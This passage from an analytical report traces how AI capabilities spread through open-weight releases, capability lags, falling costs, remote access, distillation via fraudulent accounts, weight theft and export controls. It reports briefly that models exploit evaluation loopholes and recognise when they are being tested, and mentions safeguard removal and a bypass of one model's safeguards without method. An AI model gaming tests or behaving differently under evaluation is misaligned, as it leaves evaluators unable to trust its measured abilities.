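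According to the law firm Freshfields, the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission presumes that it does if the modification uses more compute than the threshold. If the modifier does not know and cannot estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

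These thresholds are high. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, then by the usual rule of thumb, someone retraining the whole model would have to use more than 5 trillion further tokens to cross the threshold. A fine-tune on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand books, uses a fifty-thousandth of that. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little compute that probably none of the uncensored models in these studies would count as new.

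Because the threshold is a ratio, whether a modification crosses it depends on how much compute the original model took. Extra training of 10^24 operations would create a new model if the original took 2 × 10^24, but not if it took 10^25. More capable models often took more compute, so a modifier who starts from one can train it further before the result counts as a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that further training by the original developer never creates a new model, however much compute it uses.

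The Commission set the threshold to spare small developers paperwork, and it seems well suited to that purpose. But a register of legally new models would measure spread poorly, since it would omit nearly every derivative on Hugging Face.

Private licences can apply to much smaller changes. Google's licence for its Gemma models restricts how people may use them and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence. But Laufer and colleagues examined about 320,000 links between parent models and their derivatives and found that the licence changed in 15 per cent of them, generally to a more permissive one. When derivatives of Gemma changed licence, they most often switched to one without restrictions on use.

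## The time a capability takes to reach open models and cheap hardware

Counts of releases and derivatives do not show how quickly a new skill spreads from the leading developers to everyone else. Researchers estimate this by comparing dates. For a score s on some test, the capability lag is:

lag at s = date the first open model reached s − date the first closed model reached s

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model, came out on 7 August 2025 and scored 150.0. The first open-weight model to reach 150 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The lag at 150 was 256 days.

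Epoch AI nevertheless puts the average lag for January to May 2026 at only four months, because it uses different rules. For each day in the period, its researchers take the best open model so far and find the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculate the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, even if the closed model is probably better. If the rule instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months.

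Epoch AI also starts counting later than the formula does, on the day the closed frontier moved beyond the open model's level rather than the day a closed model first reached it. If Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass Kimi K2.6's score, in November 2025, then Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its release day by this count, even under the stricter rule. The formula's eight months is more relevant to someone preparing a defence, because the capability already existed in August.

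### Months behind and points behind

Researchers also report how many points the best open model trails the best closed one on a given day. If the frontier rises steadily, the score gap and the lag are related:

score gap ≈ points the frontier gains per year × lag in years

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without this ability. If open models trail by 12 months and the frontier gains 6 points a year, the gap is 6 points. If the lag then halves to 6 months but the frontier speeds up to 14 points a year, the gap grows to 7 points, so open models are further behind in capability even though they trail by less time.

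The formula also provides a check on Epoch AI's average. The score gap for January to May 2026 was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent rate. That is closer to the stricter estimate of six months than to the headline figure of four months.

Open models can have a short lag and still score well below the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index from the company Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. No open model had reached that score, so nobody could yet know how long the lag at that level would be. An average of completed lags leaves out the levels that open models have not reached, which may be the hardest ones.

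A small gap in performance can also correspond to a long lag in time. Stanford's institute for AI research, HAI (2026), reported that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, and described the gap as effectively closed. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind.

### Why the estimates disagree

The newest general estimate below is Raschka's ranking of 3 December 2026. The newest estimate for hacking is from October, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

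| Estimate | Models and skills compared | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models, general index, average since January 2023 | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general index, average since January 2026 | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
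| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 3 |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. In DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, included two that were not public, and found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro came within six points of GPT-5.5 on every maths and science test, but scored 46 per cent to GPT-5.5's 79 on a set of abstract puzzles that developers could not easily train on.

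CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, whereas Epoch AI compares closed models with open ones. The two comparisons usually involve the same models, but not always, because Alibaba keeps the weights of some Qwen models private.

The groups also measure the lag at different times. CAISI and AISI measure how far behind a particular model was at its release, while Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in a period. The lag is shortest on the day a strong open model appears, then grows by a day each day until a better one replaces it. This should make CAISI's estimates shorter than Epoch AI's, but they are longer, so the differences in tests and matching rules must more than offset the effect of timing.

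An older estimate of the lag, six months to a year, is still cited. Casper and colleagues give this figure, citing work from 2024 and 2025. Zhang writes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, repeats an Epoch AI estimate of the same length. Zhang credits that estimate to Somala and Emberson, whose August 2025 study for Epoch AI covered models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. If the figure comes from that study, it probably overstates the lag for the largest open models.

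The estimates also disagree on the trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025 and had narrowed to 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, but the earlier figure is an average over almost three years, so the difference is weak evidence of recent change. Epoch AI also adopted a new statistical method for its index in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, so its later lags may not be comparable with these.

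### Lags in dangerous skills

People often use general scores as a stand-in for dangerous skills because far more data exist for general scores. But the lag in general capability can be longer or shorter than the lag in a dangerous skill. CAISI found GLM-5.2 further behind overall than in hacking, whereas Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for hacking than for general capability. A fixed correction would therefore not convert a general lag into the lag for a dangerous skill.

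AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. A data analyst could attempt the easiest, while the hardest normally take more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

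The lag also depends on how reliably a model has to succeed. Mythos Preview first completed the network attack in April 2026, and Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July, so the lag for a single success was about three months. The best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, and no open model had matched that rate, which matters to an attacker with only one target.

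Strait's estimate of the lag implied that open models would match Mythos Preview between September and November 2026. The American developer's report that Z.ai's newest model roughly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks is consistent with this forecast. Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3, counted back from its publication in October, also suggests that the model matched the best closed models of March or April. The forecast seems to have been about right for building attacks, but one developer's report is weak evidence for the whole range of hacking skills.

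The closest thing to a measured lag for biology comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss study, in which the retrained open model did about as well as o3, released less than four months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because o3 was not necessarily the first closed model to reach that level. The tests also measured knowledge and troubleshooting on paper. Zhang points out that on one of these tests, the best open and closed models were already within five points of the estimated human expert score. Such a test may soon stop distinguishing between models, even if some could help someone in a laboratory much more than others.

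### When a lag misleads

Developers can train a model to do well on well-known tests without improving it as much at other tasks. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because open-model developers optimise harder for the public ones. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

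Moonshot AI's results for Kimi K3 raise a similar problem. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, counts 35 benchmarks in the company's published results. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, the British and American institutes found it far behind the best closed models in hacking. Moonshot AI's figures could all be accurate and still mislead readers about how far Kimi K3 lags in that skill.

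Tests also become less useful once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. A later, better model can barely score higher, so the lag appears to vanish. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview are a clear example.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025, school mathematics competition | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 91.4 | 92.9 |
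| PortBench, private software test | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench, attacks on part of a browser | 21.4 | 57.2 |

On the mathematics test, the open model appears to be ahead, although the difference is within the margin of error. The evaluator's small choices matter more on such tests. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended instructions for the mathematics questions. Without them, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower, which would be enough to add months to a lag.

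Stanford HAI cites a review that found that 2 per cent of the questions in one mathematics benchmark and 42 per cent in another were invalid. A model can raise its score on the second benchmark by learning the mistakes in the answer key. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations and recognise when they are being tested, so a score may overstate or understate a model's skill.

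Lag measurements can also miss models that closed developers have not released. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Measuring from the announcement instead of the release would add almost four months to any lag behind o3, although OpenAI may have changed the model in between. Outsiders cannot make this correction when a developer announces nothing. Epoch AI needs enough public test results to score a model, so its lags probably understate how far open models trail the best existing ones.

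Extending a trend line is riskier still. In mid-2026 the AI company Doubleword extended a line through the lags on one benchmark and found that it reached zero around 3 December. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) presented this as a joke, then repeated the exercise for 18 benchmarks. Raschka's ranking from 3 December still had the best open model three months behind.

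### From open models to a single graphics card

The largest open models need a rack of expensive chips, so a capability can reach open models well before it reaches people's homes. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that capabilities reach models that run on one top gaming card 6 to 12 months after they first appear in a closed model. Nvidia's RTX 5090, one such card, cost under $2,500 at the time. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for open models of any size was 5 to 22 months, which overlaps with this range.

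The result also depends on the test here. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and Epoch AI's data show when a small open model first matched it on each of four measures.

| Measure | GPT-4o's score | First small open model to match it | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 49 | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 6.5 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 30 | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 6.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 74 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, January 2025 | 8.3 |
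| LMArena, ratings by users | 1,343 | Gemma 3 27B, March 2025 | 10.0 |

The lag is longest where users compared the models' answers. This fits Epoch AI's warning that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for specific benchmarks, and that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Compression may also lengthen the lag. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, twice the memory of an RTX 5090, so the card's owner has to run a compressed copy that may be slightly less capable.

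The estimate is also more than a year old. Developers have since released much larger open models, such as Kimi K3, which do not fit on any gaming card. The lag to the best open model could therefore shrink while the lag to a home computer stays the same. Most serious attackers can rent a server, however, so the lag to a home computer mainly indicates when a capability reaches people who have little money or strongly want to avoid leaving records with a cloud company.

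### The falling price of a given capability

A capability also spreads when it becomes cheaper to use, whether or not any open model has it. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. One of its examples fell much faster. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, which is a 750-fold fall. The two figures cover different periods, so they need converting:

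750-fold in 18 months = 750^(1/1.5) ≈ 83-fold a year

13-fold a year = 13^1.5 ≈ 47-fold in 18 months

The price in the example still fell about six times as fast as the general rate, probably because it started high. If the test was GPQA Diamond, only the newest and most expensive reasoning models could score 75 per cent in January 2025. OpenAI's o1 had reached that score the month before. The price could then fall a long way once smaller models matched that score. The general rate covers many scores and tests, including some whose price had already dropped.

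Other estimates vary just as widely. In an earlier study of six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were all recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the typical fall at 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

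Part of the variation comes from the unit of measurement. Epoch AI's earlier study used the price per million tokens, but a reasoning model may use many more tokens for each answer, so the price per token can fall faster than the cost of solving a problem. *The Price of Progress* cites research in which the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another.

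AISI compared the cost of running pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later and performed about as well overall, cost $0.28, making it about 45 times cheaper, at least on these easier tasks. The saving was much smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and an attacker with other hardware might pay more or less.

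Closed models can also be cheap. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, with GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more, depending on the benchmark.

Epoch AI estimates that developers also need about six times less compute each year to train a model of a given capability. At that rate, a model that takes 290 days to train on 10,000 H100s would take about 48 days on the same hardware one year later. More developers can then train a model with that capability, including some who would release the weights when the original developer would not.

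### Time to prepare

The lag roughly sets the length of Toner's adaptation buffer, the time defenders have before a capability becomes common. They are ready in time if:

time to notice the capability + time to prepare < lag

Suppose evaluators need one month to recognise a new hacking skill, and an open model acquires it after six months. A software company that can fix its product in three weeks would be ready in time, but a hospital that needs 18 months to replace old equipment would not, even if the lag doubled. To judge whether the lag is long enough, governments would therefore need data on how quickly different organisations install fixes, which no benchmark of AI models provides.

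By recent estimates, defenders have little time. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in April 2026 that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

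Critics also doubt that defenders can use the time as well as attackers can. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend against a breach. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one success, while defenders have to cover every weakness with AI tools they do not yet fully trust. Early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

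Delangue's argument is strongest where one supplier can protect many users at once, as when a browser company sends out an automatic update. But even then, a fix can help attackers first. Firefox's developers publish the code of security fixes before the updates reach users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, and that the victim had only to click once. A lag of several months no longer helps against this kind of attack, because an open model already has the skill and users are exposed from the time a fix is published until they receive it.

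## Access, distillation and theft: transfers with no delivery to count

A capability lag ends when an open model acquires a skill, but by then other people may have had access to that skill for months. Customers can use a closed model through its developer's service, rivals can train their own models on its answers, and thieves can copy its weights. None of these transfers involves a shipment or a public release that could be counted. The companies involved hold most of the evidence and publish little of it.

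### Remote access

When a customer uses a closed model, the developer can log the account, the payment, the IP address and the content of each request. If the customer goes through a cloud company, that company holds some of the records. These logs could support better statistics than SIPRI has for weapons, because they cover use as well as possession.

Outsiders get only summaries. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, has given figures by country since September 2025:

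usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ its share of the world's working-age people

Israel's index of about 7 meant that its people used Claude about seven times as much as their share of the world's working-age population would suggest. Such figures depend on knowing where users are. A country with 0.1 per cent of the world's working-age people and 0.2 per cent of the use has an index of 2. If a reseller there starts passing on requests from abroad that amount to another 0.2 per cent, the index rises to about 4, although residents use the model no more than before.

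Resale is common enough to matter. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers who get around this with networks of fraudulent accounts. One network included more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to the number of users, because one reseller may hold 20,000 accounts and serve any number of customers.

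Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that people most often set up fraudulently. A later fall in the number of suspicious accounts could mean that the checks worked or that resellers had become better at disguising their accounts.

### A model that Europe gained and lost

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model with advanced hacking skills. Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use it to find flaws in their own software before attackers did. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic opened the programme to Europe, and ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and NATO gained access, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*.

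They lost access ten days later, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the order also covered foreigners who worked for Anthropic.

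Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. The Free Press Journal's account suggests that the company had no reliable way to sort its customers by nationality at such short notice. Anthropic also had to ask Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. A company may have detailed logs of what its customers do without knowing their nationality.

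MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also say the department overstated its reason for acting.

Anthropic announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the order, and it began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The date when the European organisations got Mythos 5 back is less clear. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give 1 July, but according to the statement that MLex summarises, Anthropic had clearance to release Mythos 5 to American organisations and still had to coordinate with the government over other partners, including foreign ones. The Europeans probably waited longer, so a dataset that used the permission date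 would confuse authorisation with delivery.

A country that sells a fighter jet can refuse to supply spare parts, but it can't switch the aircraft off and take it back. Access to a model is more like a loan, but ENISA's first ten days with Mythos 5 would fall short of SIPRI's three-month minimum for loans and leases. That threshold is reasonable for tanks, because an army that returns a borrowed tank after ten days has gained little. But an organisation that used Mythos 5 for ten days could keep every flaw it had found and every program the model had written.

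The rule is also hard to apply to subscriptions. A customer who renews a monthly subscription for three years never signs a three-month contract. Whoever compiles the data would have to go by the actual length of use, and even that is a poor measure of how much the customer gained. Suppose one agency has access for 300 days and runs 50 tasks, while another has access for 10 days and runs 5,000. A list of users would count them equally, and a count of days would give the first agency 30 times as much access, even though it ran a hundredth as many tasks.

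Governments can also change who has access without publishing anything. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the June order most likely rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export licence. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters, but never before with such broad effect on an AI model. The public learned of the June order because Anthropic announced it. A list of restrictions compiled from public records would omit any order whose recipient stayed silent.

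### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can train its model to imitate a stronger model's answers, or have the stronger model invent practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. When a rival distils a company's model through a customer account, the main trace is in that company's logs.

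OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, and in February 2026 it told a US House committee that the attempts were continuing. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

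| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

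The average is about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Anthropic detected the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of near-identical prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It would be less likely to notice a smaller or more varied campaign, so the total may be too low. Parts of the total could also be too high, because resellers mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers and Anthropic had to separate them.

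Anthropic gave fairly specific evidence about who was responsible. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. Some other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic competes with all three developers.

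DeepSeek had already responded to the earlier suspicions about OpenAI's models. In material published with its *Nature* article on R1 in September 2025, it denied deliberately including synthetic data when it first trained the model underlying R1, and said the web pages it had used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This reply does not address Anthropic's later accusation, but it describes another way abilities may spread. If people post a model's answers online and a developer later collects the pages, no company's logs will show any distillation.

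Press accounts also differ on what kind of offence this was. The Hacker News (2026) called the extraction illegal, and Fortune (2026) reported an allegation that the developers had violated corporate law. Anthropic's post cites the company's terms of service and regional restrictions. Anyone counting "illicit transfers" would have to decide whether a breach of contract qualifies, especially since distillation is standard industry practice.

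### How much ability distillation transfers

Anthropic argues that the three developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It published no measurement of this, and it has an interest in the claim, which it uses to defend export controls on chips. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with Claude's answers and one without, and compare their scores. Only the accused developers could run that test on their models.

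The number of exchanges gives a rough indication of how much capability was transferred. The small model that matched GPT-4o on general knowledge in January 2025 was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. A few hundred thousand good examples can therefore noticeably improve a model that is already competent. A single coding task can take many exchanges, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may represent far fewer tasks. At 30 exchanges per task, they would amount to about 430,000 tasks.

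DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the examples it used for the small Qwen model, and in some of them Claude only graded answers. On volume alone, Anthropic's argument is much weaker for DeepSeek than for MiniMax. MiniMax also seems to have valued the answers highly. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

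The targets that Anthropic lists do not include hacking or biology as such, but coding and tool use are a large part of what an automated hacker needs, so some dangerous skill may have been transferred with them. Anthropic also warns that the resulting models are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. That is plausible, because a developer who collects useful answers about coding will collect few refusals. The developer could still decide separately to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

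Distillation somewhat resembles licensed production, which SIPRI counts in full. But the maker of a distilled model gets no design and may build a quite different model. In that respect distillation is closer to teaching foreign engineers, which SIPRI leaves out. SIPRI's definition of a transfer also requires the supplier to hand something over voluntarily, which Anthropic plainly did not do.

Someone compiling the statistics could instead try to credit Anthropic with a share of each accused developer's model, much as SIPRI did with licensed weapons until 2006. That share would be even harder to estimate than the imported share of a weapon, because imported parts have invoices.

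### Theft of weights and methods

A thief can copy a model's weights by breaking into the developer's computers or getting help from an employee. A model as large as Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Copying it would take about 37 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. At a hundredth of that speed it would take about two and a half days, but the traffic might attract less attention. The developer would still have its own copy, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The best evidence would be network records, which a skilled intruder could disguise or delete.

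The best-known cases involve leaks and stolen documents. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. Such documents can help a rival train its own models even if it never obtains any weights.

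The public may also hear of a theft late. An intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology, but the break-in became public only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it. Yearly counts of known thefts would therefore keep being revised, as the UN Register's figures are. They would also rise if companies became better at detecting intrusions or more willing to admit them.

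Suppose a government steals the weights of the best closed model and runs them on chips it already owns. Chip exports do not change, and no release, download or derivative appears. Researchers compare public models, so they still estimate a lag of several months, even though the government has had the capability since the day of the theft. If its companies later release a model distilled from the stolen one, the estimated lag will shorten, and this will look like ordinary progress.

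SIPRI's database also leaves out captured weapons. However, an army that loses a hundred tanks usually knows it, and photographs of the captured tanks often circulate, while an AI developer may never find out that someone has copied its model's weights.

### Intangible transfers in export law

Export law also covers transfers that never pass through a port. For example, a company may need a licence to email a design to a foreign partner. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explains how the existing rules apply to AI models, algorithms and training data. The main international reference is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees on lists of military goods and civilian goods with military uses.

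A model can fall under these rules as software or as technology. Software needs a licence if a list describes it, or if its maker "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology, meaning information such as blueprints or formulae, needs a licence only if it is "required" to achieve the performance that puts an item on the list.

A model trained on radar images to guide a particular missile would probably meet one of these tests. A general model that can help with missile software, payroll systems and computer viruses might well meet neither, because nobody designed it specially for the missile and engineers could build the missile without it. Brockmann suggests looking for signs of intent in how the developer chose and labelled the training data. He also notes that states interpret the criteria differently, so two governments could classify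 the same model in different ways.

The rules generally exempt basic scientific research and anything in the public domain. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people abroad can usually download them without a licence. The exemption is sensible, since a licence could hardly stop people from copying a public file, but licensing records therefore omit the releases that reach the most people.

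"Catch-all" controls require a licence for an unlisted model if the recipient wants it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military purposes in a country under a UN arms embargo. They could cover a general model that helps someone make a biological weapon. In practice, they work only if somebody knows or suspects the recipient's purpose.

Customs officers cannot inspect a file sent over the internet, so enforcement depends on audits and digital forensics. Brockmann adds that some companies and researchers don't realise they are exporters. Licensing statistics are therefore likely to cover specialised military models from arms companies fairly well, but general models, which cause most of the concern about hacking, very poorly.

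### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published draft rules that name AI models directly. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. For example, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, it would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws.

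The draft sets numerical thresholds for large models. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), citing a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, lists them as more than 10^26 operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Because the last threshold is a ranking, a model could drop below it without becoming less capable if other developers released better ones. Kimi K3 exceeds the parameter limit, but the draft exempts technology that is already public.

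On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The public could comment until 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have taken effect by early December.

Since 16 October, however, a temporary rule in the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) has required companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let it come under foreign control. They must name the recipient and destination, describe the technology and its purpose, and give the expected value. The ministry wants the information partly to gauge export demand, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

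The table shows which transfers of a restricted Chinese model the government would have on record. The entries on registration are partly inferred, because the announcement does not cover every case.

| Transfer | Temporary registration | Licensing under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developer installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Probably | Yes |
| Developer installs it in its own cloud abroad | Unclear | Yes, with automatic approval in lower-risk cases |
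| Developer publishes the weights for the first time | Apparently | Yes, with automatic approval |
| Foreign customers use it through an app, website or programming interface | Probably not | No |
| People abroad copy weights that are already public | No | No |
| A foreign rival distils the model or steals its weights | No | No |

The draft's largest omission is remote use, which it deliberately leaves out. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) points out that this omission could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad. The draft also leaves out lightweight versions that run on a customer's device, even though these give foreign users a set of weights.

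Open releases fit the registration form badly. According to the account that Stan quotes, DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", though neither company had confirmed this. The form has fields for a recipient and a destination, but a developer that publishes weights has no particular recipient and cannot know where they will go. One registration could be followed by a million downloads or none, and the expected value would not help distinguish these cases because downloads are normally free.

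China's records could not simply be added to American ones, because the two countries' rules differ on remote use. The US order of June 2026 treated remote use by a foreigner as something export law could forbid, whereas the Chinese draft does not count it as an export of the model. If a German engineer put the same question to Mythos 5 and to a restricted Chinese model, the first request could have needed an American licence, but the second would not need a Chinese one.

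## Tracing weapons and AI systems found in use

Licences, shipping records and download counts all start with the supplier. Investigators can also start with a weapon that someone has already used and trace it back to its source. This approach can reveal smuggled and stolen weapons, which official statistics mostly miss. In principle, it could also reveal AI models that were stolen or secretly rented.

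### From a captured rifle to its first buyer

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) is an independent organisation that traces weapons from war zones. It started in 2011, according to the World Customs Organization. Its teams inspect weapons that government forces have recovered, that fighters have surrendered or hidden, or that rebels still hold. They photograph every item and record the date and place, as CAR's *Field Work* explains. They occasionally use pictures from social media but do not base investigations on them.

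Small Arms Survey (2009) divides tracing into two steps. Investigators first identify the individual weapon from its design and markings, then ask the states that made and imported it to look up who has owned it. The design often reveals the type and maker, but thousands of rifles share a design, and only the serial number identifies a particular one.

CAR's director, James Bevan, described a typical request in HuffPost UK's *This British Company Has Tracked Half A Million Illegal Weapons Fuelling Conflicts*. CAR sends the serial number and detailed photographs to the government of the country where the weapon was made and asks who first received it. CAR then asks that recipient who received it next, and so on down the chain. Investigators hope to find where the weapon left legal ownership, but a single missing record can stop the trace.

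Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* describes two pistols marked with the name of Girsan, a Turkish manufacturer. When CAR contacted Girsan, the company confirmed that it had made one of them and identified the other as an unlicensed copy. A count based on markings alone would have recorded both as Turkish. Girsan's sales records could show who first bought the genuine pistol, but they can't help trace the copy because someone else made and sold it.

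The result depends partly on Girsan's own statement, and a company that had broken an arms embargo would have a motive to call its own pistol a fake. CAR's photographs offer some protection against this because other people can use them to compare the two weapons. Smugglers also try to prevent tracing by removing serial numbers. The Firearm Blog (2014) shows a Chinese Type 56 rifle with a partly erased serial number, which CAR traced to Sudan.

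### What captured weapons show about totals

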